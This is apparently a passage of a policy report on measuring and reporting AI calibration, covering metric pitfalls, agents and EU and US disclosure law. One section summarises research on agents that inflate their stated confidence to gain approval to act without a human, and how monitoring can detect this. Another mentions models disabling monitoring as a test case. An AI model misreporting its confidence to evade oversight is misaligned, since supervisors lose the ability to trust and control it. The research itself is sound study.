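Reuel and colleagues kept the requirements light because evaluators had largely ignored earlier formats with long forms. Their system awards no grades and sets no pass mark. In the results they collected, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders had published 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers none. Since the system draws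 on results already published elsewhere, the gaps describe existing practice. They don't show whether developers will disclose more once readers can see what is missing.

The system also flags results when two parties' scores for the same model differ by more than five points, regardless of sample size. Suppose two testers each draw their own 100 questions and test a model whose true accuracy is 69%. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 40% of the time. With 10,000 questions each, a three-point difference would almost certainly be real, but the system would not flag it. Readers would need the standard error, which is optional, to tell chance differences from real ones.

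### Gaming the ECE

A rule that named only ECE would be easy to satisfy. In the example of 100 answers, the model that assigns 69% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0, so it would rank above the more informative model with three levels of confidence. A developer could produce this result knowing only the model's average accuracy on similar questions.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a way of splitting the Brier score, published by Murphy in 1973, that exposes the trick:

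Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σ (share of answers in group) × (accuracy in group − confidence in group)²

Resolution = Σ (share of answers in group) × (accuracy in group − overall accuracy)²

Uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the model's confidence separates its better answers from its worse ones.

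| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three confidence levels | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.214 | 0.198 |
| 69% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

The model that always gives 69% confidence removes a small miscalibration but loses resolution three times as large. A developer that published all three terms of the score (miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty) could not hide this loss.

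ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. In the variant of the example where the model gets 12 of its 20 least confident answers right, the ECE is 0.07 with three groups. With one group, overconfidence at the top cancels underconfidence at the bottom, and the ECE falls to 0.03. With one answer in each group it rises to 0.36, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot match a confidence of 70%. No evaluator would choose these extremes, but Lin and colleagues note that ordinary choices, such as groups of equal width or equal size, can change which method scores best. Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards name the grouping method or show that the result holds under several. Both September papers also point to the Brier score, which needs no groups, although splitting it into Murphy's three terms does.

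### What proper scoring rules fix

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is p and the model states q,

Expected penalty = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, so a false report can't help. The second term doesn't depend on q. It is largest when p is 50% and smallest when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

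A comparison of two models' Brier scores therefore mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives 85% confidence has an expected score of 0.0575, far better than the 0.214 of the model that always gives 69%, although the first is underconfident by ten points and the second is perfectly calibrated. A reader who took the Brier score as a measure of calibration would rank them the wrong way round. AUROC doesn't measure calibration either, because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, it depends only on the order of the confidence figures. A model that gave 99%, 98% and 97% instead of 90%, 70% and 50% would keep the same AUROC but become very overconfident.

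A proper scoring rule also can't correct errors in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test behind OpenAI's GPT-4 calibration diagrams, and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that sensibly gives low probability to an answer wrongly marked correct loses marks under any scoring rule, so Ravikumar makes accurate answer keys a condition of the proposal.

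### Models that answer different questions

A model's calibration figure covers only the questions it attempts, because an abstention leaves no answer to mark. Ravikumar re-scored OpenAI's published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, which left between 0.9% and 75.3% of questions unattempted. Five of the models appear below. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the penalty times the percentage of incorrect ones.

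| Model | Not attempted | Correct | Incorrect | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.9% | 8.6% | 90.5% | −81.9 | −172.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| A model that never answers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

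A calibration figure for Claude 3 Haiku would cover a quarter of the questions, while one for GPT-4o mini would cover nearly all of them. The 100-answer example shows how much this difference can matter when a model's answers and confidence stay the same and only its rule for abstaining changes.

| Model answers if its confidence is at least | Coverage | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.198 |
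| 70% | 80% | 0.063 | 0.185 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.170 |

Ravikumar warns that a model that answers only when confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone. In the example, the Brier score improves steadily as the model answers fewer questions, but the ECE improves and then gets worse, because this model is most overconfident where it is most certain. A reader who doesn't know what share of the questions the model answered can't tell whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

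Ravikumar proposes publishing coverage beside every calibration figure and making strict comparisons between models only at the same coverage. A redesigned test would also record a confidence for each question. If the test included a best guess on questions where the model would normally abstain, evaluators could calculate calibration on the full set and at any level of coverage. The forced guesses would not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use, so a developer would still need to report the model's normal abstention rate.

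Another objection is that a model that never answers beats all eight real ones, as the last row of the SimpleQA table shows. Ravikumar replies that this happens only when no model's accuracy on attempted questions exceeds the confidence target implied by the penalty, which is 50% for a penalty of one and 67% for a penalty of two. None of the eight did better than 47%. At a target just below 38%, four of them would beat the model that never answers. Ravikumar therefore wants scores at many penalties instead of one. The problem has also shrunk since 2024, as the leading models of late 2026 score around 50 on AA-Omniscience with a penalty of one.

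Rewarding abstention could also hurt some users more than others. A model may decline medical questions in Swahili far more often than in English, and an overall abstention rate would not show this. The caution is appropriate if the model finds the Swahili questions harder, but if it could answer them equally well, Swahili speakers get needlessly worse service. Ravikumar proposes reporting the model's abstention rate and its accuracy on attempted questions for each group, with questions matched for difficulty, so that readers can tell whether the extra abstention is justified.

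### Errors that cancel out

A model can be overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others and still look perfectly calibrated overall. In the example, the model gave 30 answers at 70% confidence and got 21 right, which is exactly 70%. Suppose that 15 of the questions were on organic chemistry and 15 on inorganic chemistry, and that the model got 7 of the organic ones right and 14 of the inorganic ones. It would be overconfident by about 23 points on organic chemistry and underconfident by about 23 points on inorganic chemistry, but neither ECE nor a reliability diagram for all 30 answers would show a gap.

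Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such patterns without deciding in advance where they might be. They trained a program to place questions close together when a model made similar calibration errors on them, then averaged the errors in each neighbourhood and checked the result on questions they had held back. They tested 12 models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, calibration error varied more between regions in larger models.

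All 12 were base models, which have not been post-trained, so the figures may not apply to the assistants people use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them partly because base models' confidence spans a wider range, which makes patterns easier to see.

Ravikumar's breakdown by subject and difficulty would identify the problem in the chemistry example, but would miss regions that don't follow subject labels. Those labels did not explain the pattern Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in the dataset they examined most closely. Outsiders could search for such regions if developers released each question with the model's confidence and score, but developers could not release this data for tests they keep private to prevent memorisation.

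### When confidence decides who acts

So far, the only reward for a model's stated confidence has been a good calibration score. This changes when an AI agent must report enough confidence before it may act without human approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an agent cannot always choose the most useful action while also reporting its true chance of success and acting without approval.

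Suppose a supervisor approves an action only if the agent's reported confidence reaches a threshold t, and the best action has a chance p of success that is below t. An honest agent gets no approval. An agent that overstates its confidence and reports t loses some of its calibration score but collects the reward R for the task. With weight w₁ on calibration, measured by the Brier score, and w₂ on completing approved tasks, overstating pays whenever

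w₂ × R > w₁ × (t − p)²

With a threshold of 90% and a true chance of 70%, the right-hand side is 0.04 × w₁. If the weights are equal, the agent gains by overstating its confidence on any task worth more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Brier score is still a proper rule here, but the agent is no longer trying to maximise it alone.

The proof assumes that the agent knows its chance of success exactly, that the supervisor can't see that chance, and that for some tasks the best action falls short of the threshold. Real models don't know their chances exactly. Lovén and colleagues reply that the scheming agent is only a convenient way to describe what training rewards. In experiments on three families of open models, selecting outputs by such a reward did inflate reported confidence. The theorem also rules out only a perfect score on all three goals, so an agent could still come close on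 each.

The proof also assumes that calibration means each report equals the true probability for that particular action. This matters for reporting rules because the impossibility can disappear under the usual definition, which averages over all reports made at the same confidence. An agent could report its average success rate every time and, if that average were above the threshold, get approval for every action, risky or safe. It would pass an ECE audit with a gap of zero, just like the model that always says 69%.

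Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. The agent can hand tasks below the threshold to a competent person, provided that something other than its own incentives enforces this. Or a separate model, trained only for accuracy, can supply the confidence figure, which works if it has as much information about the task as the agent does. Detecting inflated confidence through monitoring alone takes a lot of data. By their bound, about 600 observations are enough to detect an overstatement of ten points with error rates of 5%, and about 2,400 are enough for five points. A developer that reports an agent's calibration should therefore say whether the agent's stated confidence had consequences during the test, since calibration measured without them may not hold when approval depends on that confidence.

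### Long answers

Evaluators have no agreed definition of calibration for an answer several paragraphs long. If each of 30 claims in an answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, the whole answer has only a 40% chance of being free of errors. An evaluator could report either figure as the model's confidence, depending on whether they assess individual claims or the whole answer.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) assesses calibration by claim rather than by answer. The model writes its answer as separate factual claims, with a confidence for each, and a checker compares every claim with outside sources. An evaluator can then calculate ECE and the Brier score over the claims. This fits how people use chatbots but, as with OpenAI's factuality tests, the result depends on the checker's accuracy.

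*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids the need for a checker by using tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA sequence. It tested more than 50 models, mostly using token probabilities to measure confidence. The models' confidence distinguished right from wrong fairly well for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, but much worse for single entries. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration changed less with the size of the unit.

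Their results also complicate the earlier finding that reasoning models are better calibrated. Reasoning improved accuracy and ECE in their tests, but the gain in accuracy statistically explained the improvement in ECE, and confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Amit and colleagues found a similar conflict when they corrected confidence figures after the fact: the method that lowered ECE most also worsened the ranking of answers. A developer that tuned its model to meet a required ECE could make the confidence figures less useful to someone deciding which line to check.

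These findings may not transfer to legal memos, because a matrix or DNA sequence has one right answer and a legal memo has many acceptable versions. Ravikumar leaves long answers out of the proposal and calls them its main open extension, conceding that much of the unreliability people encounter in practice occurs there. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want research on long answers to proceed alongside reporting on simpler tests. Their position is a fair reply to anyone who would postpone all reporting, but readers can still infer little about a model's calibration in a five-paragraph reply from its calibration on multiple-choice questions.

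### Agents

For an agent that takes many steps, calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration on the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step task where each step succeeds half the time and the agent states 50% confidence in each, which is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two figures gives the task a 25% chance of success. But with the same confidence figures, if a single coin toss decides both steps and both need heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds.

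Researchers have responded by defining confidence as the chance that the whole task succeeds, estimated either during the run or after it. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent states at each step how likely the task is to succeed, given everything so far. This avoids marking single steps as right or wrong, which often makes no sense when several routes lead to a solution. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates the chance of success from a coding agent's complete run, using the model's internal states. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also scores complete runs, using a separate program trained on token probabilities from throughout the run.

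A user who wants to stop an agent before it deletes something needs a warning during the run, while someone deciding whether to accept finished code can wait until the end. The two methods for complete runs also rely on data that developers of closed models often do not release, and they measure how well an added program predicts success, not whether the agent's own statements can be trusted.

Lin and colleagues propose measuring calibration during the run. At fixed checkpoints, evaluators would compare predicted with actual success across all runs that got that far, and publish a separate expected calibration error (ECE) for each checkpoint. In their test of four models with up to 50 steps per task, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. The late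 figures are based on fewer runs and a different mix of tasks, because easy tasks may already have finished.

Calibration scores also depend on small scoring conventions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* counts a missing confidence figure as 50%, so an agent that succeeded on half its tasks and never stated its confidence would get an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, a perfect score. A reporting standard for agents would need to specify what event the confidence refers to, when the agent states it, and how missing figures are scored.

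## What European and American law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois expressly require developers to report how well calibrated their models are or to include error bars with test scores. European rules do require developers to account for uncertainty in their conclusions about risk, but most of what they report about it goes to a regulator in confidence. The state laws require developers to publish a report but let them decide most of what it contains.

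### The AI Act's documentation duties

The AI Act has two layers of duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Article 53 applies to every provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the European market. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

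Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), providers must keep technical documentation that covers the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". They must give it "upon request" to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but they don't have to publish it. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Section 2 of that annex requires providers of systemic-risk models to add a "detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", which must cover the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations.

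A provider could meet this wording by reporting only a score, because the annex does not mention calibration, confidence intervals or the number of questions. The AI Office could argue that a score without a sample size is not a detailed description, but it would be relying on a general phrase. The annex explicitly addresses uncertainty about energy consumption, but it has no similar rule for test scores. Providers must give the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, and if they don't know it, they may estimate it from the computing resources used.

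Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. This requirement could become stricter without an amendment. If most testers published uncertainty intervals, a provider that never calculated them would find it harder to call its methods state of the art.

Providers must also give information to companies that build products on their models. Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists the minimum, and Article 53 adds the broader aim that these companies should understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the maker of a medical chatbot would want to know about that limitation. A provider that had measured this gap would have trouble justifying not disclosing it, but Article 53 does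 not require providers to measure calibration.

### Test results under the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to comply with these articles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers the documentation that every provider must keep and includes a Model Documentation Form for it. A separate chapter on safety and security covers the evaluation duties in Section 2 of Annex XI, so a rule on error bars would naturally belong there.

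The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to test their models with "high scientific and technical rigour". This includes internal validity, meaning that the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. The chapter's examples of how a developer may demonstrate internal validity include "large enough sample sizes", "measuring statistical significance and statistical power" (the chance that a test will detect a real effect), repeated runs under different conditions, and figures for how often human graders agree. Together, these examples cover most sources of evaluation uncertainty, from the choice of questions to grading errors.

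They are only examples, so a signatory must demonstrate statistical soundness but can choose how. The chapter also demands less of developers' reporting than of their testing. Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that gives all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explains how the signatory scored them, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of people and other versions of the model. The list of required contents does not include confidence intervals.

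The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The requirement fills a gap that Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 reports, none of which included example questions. Five samples can show a regulator what a test is like, but they are too few to show how accurate the grading is. If a grader marked 10% of answers wrongly, five random samples would contain no grading error 59% of the time.

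In one part of the chapter, the duties that apply can depend on a margin of error. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory then does not have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of its Model Report. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each gets about 69% right, and the correlation between their scores is 0.5. The difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so a new model that scores one point lower could really be about two points better. The chapter calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error but gives no figure.

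The chapter hardly covers the calibration of the model's own answers. The word "calibrated" does appear, but it describes tests whose results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Signatories must consider a tendency to "hallucinate" and a lack of reliability as possible sources of systemic risk. The four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A model's overconfidence about tax law would matter under the chapter only if the developer decided that it contributed to a systemic risk.

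The chapter could still help outsiders measure calibration, because it requires that evaluation teams, including independent ones, get adequate access to the model. That access may include logits, the raw scores that produce token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

### Risk verdicts under the Code of Practice

The Code goes further on the developer's uncertainty about its own verdicts. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they may do so in words. The Code gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as one example of an acceptable estimate. Anthropic's "very unlikely" would therefore be acceptable in form, even though institutions use the phrase to mean different things.

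When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, signatories must also add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The European Commission gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one factor to consider. This applies calibration to the developer, since a company whose earlier assessments were too optimistic should add a larger margin to the next one. To do this, it needs a record of how accurate those assessments were, of the kind OpenAI produced when it compared simulated and real misbehaviour.

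The Model Report must explain the safety margins and list the foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's justification for release "would no longer hold". If one of these conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. Reed and colleagues found no such conditions in the 2025 reports. A signatory can list them without estimating probabilities, which makes this duty easier to apply to rare catastrophes than a rule requiring numbers.

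Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state the "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Of the duties in European and American law for frontier models, this one comes closest to producing forecasts that someone could later score. The developer would still influence the outcome, because it also judges whether a model has reached the tier.

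### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

A signatory must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If it is acting in good faith, it may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it first sends an interim report giving its reasons for releasing the model. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also keep detailed descriptions of its tests for ten years.

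The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information. The summary needs to include only "high-level descriptions" of the results and the safeguards. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a 95% interval for every test, a safety margin and a list of conditions that would change its own conclusion, and tell the public only that the risk is low.

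Confidentiality lets a regulator read details of a biological test that nobody should publish, and a developer may be franker about its doubts in private. But outsiders have to trust that the AI Office has the time and expertise to find the weak points. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had led the drafting of this chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and noted that its employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. They had also assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover many more.

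The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The AI Office would need no new law to request error bars or calibration data when checking whether a provider complied. But each request would cover one provider and the data would go to the regulator, so it would not help users compare models.

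### Accuracy figures for high-risk systems

The AI Act has more specific rules on accuracy for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess credit. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

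These duties fall on the provider of the finished system, so they apply to a frontier developer only if it sells such a system itself. Providers can also choose which metric to report. The provider of a credit-scoring tool could report a Brier score, which would suit a product that gives probabilities, or it could instead report that 69% of the tool's decisions were correct. Neither article mentions confidence intervals.

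Under the 2024 text, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the Commission, the same package also offers simplified technical documentation to more companies.

### Public reports in three American states

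California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was signed in July 2026. The three laws share much of their wording and place most duties on "large" frontier developers, which California and Illinois define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, so the cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish can now serve as the legally required report. *N.Y.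 General Business Law Section 1421* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain almost the same list of requirements.

None of the three lists includes uncertainty. A developer could arguably comply by writing that it tested the model for biological risk and judged the risk low. California and Illinois encourage disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", but expressly do not require them. Section 1421 of the New York law contains no such encouragement.

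The laws also cover only catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes without human oversight, or a loss of control. These reports therefore do not cover confident errors in everyday medical or legal answers. The developer must also decide whether a risk is "material", which is partly a judgement about probability. The bill gives no threshold for this.

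Large developers must each publish a safety framework and comply with it, so they could bind themselves to report more. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which could include any future NIST standard on reporting error bars. The developer would not have to adopt that standard, but if its framework promised a 95% interval with every safety score, it would have to provide one. In Illinois, failing to do so could bring a fine. Enforcement makes voluntary commitments more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

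The Illinois bill also requires developers to provide the summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help outsiders compare reports, much as Reuel and colleagues did when they counted missing settings across thousands of published results. But the bill doesn't list the fields a summary must include, so a summary could report a score of 69% without showing whether it came from 100 questions or 10,000.

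The Illinois start dates are less clear than those of the other two states. The engrossed bill, a version printed before final passage, sets a date of 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks but no separate date for transparency reports. The law firm Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 1 January 2028 for both. Since the law takes effect at the start of 2027, a cautious developer might start publishing then.

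New York may be the state best placed to add detail to disclosure requirements. Its RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). If that authority covers the format of transparency reports, the office could ask for sample sizes and uncertainty intervals without new legislation.

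California and Illinois require developers to send state emergency-management agencies summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential in California, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and exempt from public-records requests in Illinois. Neither law requires the summaries to state uncertainty.

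### Misleading statements

All three states prohibit a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The prohibition does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. None of the provisions defines "misleading", so it is unclear whether omitting an error bar could break the law.

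Suppose a developer writes that its model "never attempted to disable its monitoring in our tests" without saying that it ran only 30 trials. The statement is true, but a failure rate of 9.5% would still be compatible with the result. A state attorney general could argue that a reader would take the statement as far stronger evidence than it is. The developer could reply that it reported what it observed and that competitors routinely omit the number of trials too. Common practice helps to show what is reasonable, so the omission would be harder to defend if most developers published sample sizes.

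The prohibition also affects developers that are willing to give numbers. "A 0.3% chance of catastrophe" is a more definite claim than "low risk", so it is easier to challenge. The good-faith exception removes much of this danger, because a reasonable estimate that turns out to be wrong is not unlawful. The exception would not protect a developer that published 0.3% while its own analysts put the figure at 3%. If that developer had published "low risk" instead, it might be impossible to prove that the statement differed from its analysts' view.

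The laws are stricter about information a developer removes from a report than about information that was never there. A developer may redact its reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Readers should therefore at least be able to tell when a confidence interval has been redacted, but a developer that never calculated one doesn't have to explain its absence.

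The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same amounts for New York.

### Who audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

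Under the Illinois bill, the auditor checks compliance with the law and sees the documents without redactions. It does not have to repeat any tests or decide whether the developer's risk verdict was right. A developer could pass if it ran 30 trials, followed its framework and accurately reported that it had done so. However, the audit covers the whole section of the bill it appears in, which also bans misleading statements. An auditor could therefore ask whether the evidence supports the wording of a published verdict, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's assessments.

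The European Code's outside evaluators test the model. A signatory can release a model without them if the model counts as similarly safe, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, warned that comparable transparency reports and third-party audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". This is a serious objection to requiring a single calibration figure for long answers or for agents, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. It is a weaker objection to requiring uncertainty intervals for scores on a fixed test of right-or-wrong questions, because statisticians agreed on usable formulas long ago.

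### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version on 23 July, after publishing a 269-page draft of a broader AI law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill to rely on independent verification organisations, with no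 binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally supported the revision so far.

According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the earlier draft assigned the writing of voluntary standards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Even a voluntary federal standard on error bars could have some legal effect, because the state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national standards.

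Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would also use independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of AI safety legislation in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), which is now a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

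The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Uncertainty in evaluations would then have direct legal consequences. If the limit were twice the earlier pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, would not show whether the company had exceeded it. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether to judge compliance by the central estimate or one end of the interval.

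Hashim and colleagues don't mention a duty to report calibration or error bars in any of the bills. This is weak evidence that the bills contain no such duty, since a short comparison would probably leave out such details. They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before the first audits under Illinois law.

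### The duties by instrument

"None reported" in the table means that Hashim and colleagues mention no such duty.

| Instrument | Answer calibration | Evaluation uncertainty | Risk-verdict uncertainty | Public or confidential | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Not required | Results and methods required, error bars not mentioned | Risk assessment required, no set format | Confidential, on request; some information goes to companies using the model | The Commission can evaluate models |
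| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (voluntary) | Not required | Rigorous testing required, with statistical measures as examples | Safety margin and conditions that would overturn the verdict | Full report to the AI Office, summary for the public where necessary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 (high-risk systems) | Not required | Accuracy level and metrics required, error bars not mentioned | Circumstances that could affect accuracy | In the instructions for use | Depends on the type of system |
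| California, SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Summary of risk assessments, uncertainty not mentioned | Public, except for internal-use assessments | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Not required | Not required | Summary of risk assessments, uncertainty not mentioned | Public, with redactions | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not required | Not required | Machine-readable summary of risk assessments, uncertainty not mentioned | Public, except for internal-use assessments | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
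| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | None reported | None reported | None reported | Public transparency reports in the July version | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Independent verification organisations, with approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Government evaluators inside companies |

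## Weather forecasting

Meteorologists have published probabilities for decades and routinely compare them with what happened. They started without a law like those now aimed at AI developers. Their experience is relevant to what can be learned about a forecaster from a calibration record and what is needed to keep one.

### From rain probabilities to a score

Attempts to quantify the uncertainty in weather forecasts began before 1910, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Scoring such forecasts was difficult, and meteorologists had been arguing about scoring schemes for more than half a century when Brier published his in 1950. Brier complained that existing schemes led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to predict how a forecast would be scored than to predict the weather.

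Brier's score removes that temptation because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. In his example, ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale from 0 (best) to 2. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Colleagues at the US Weather Bureau had already tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Some criticised it at first, which Brier attributed to misunderstanding or to disappointment at how rarely they could forecast rain with much confidence.

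According to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975), the Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, and some official forecast offices gave the public rain probabilities before 1965. That year the Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, introduced them nationwide, despite some initial resistance from forecasters and the public. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters could produce probabilities that were reliable, the meteorologists' word for calibrated.

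Meteorologists often summarise such results with a skill score, which compares a forecaster with someone who always gives the average frequency of rain:

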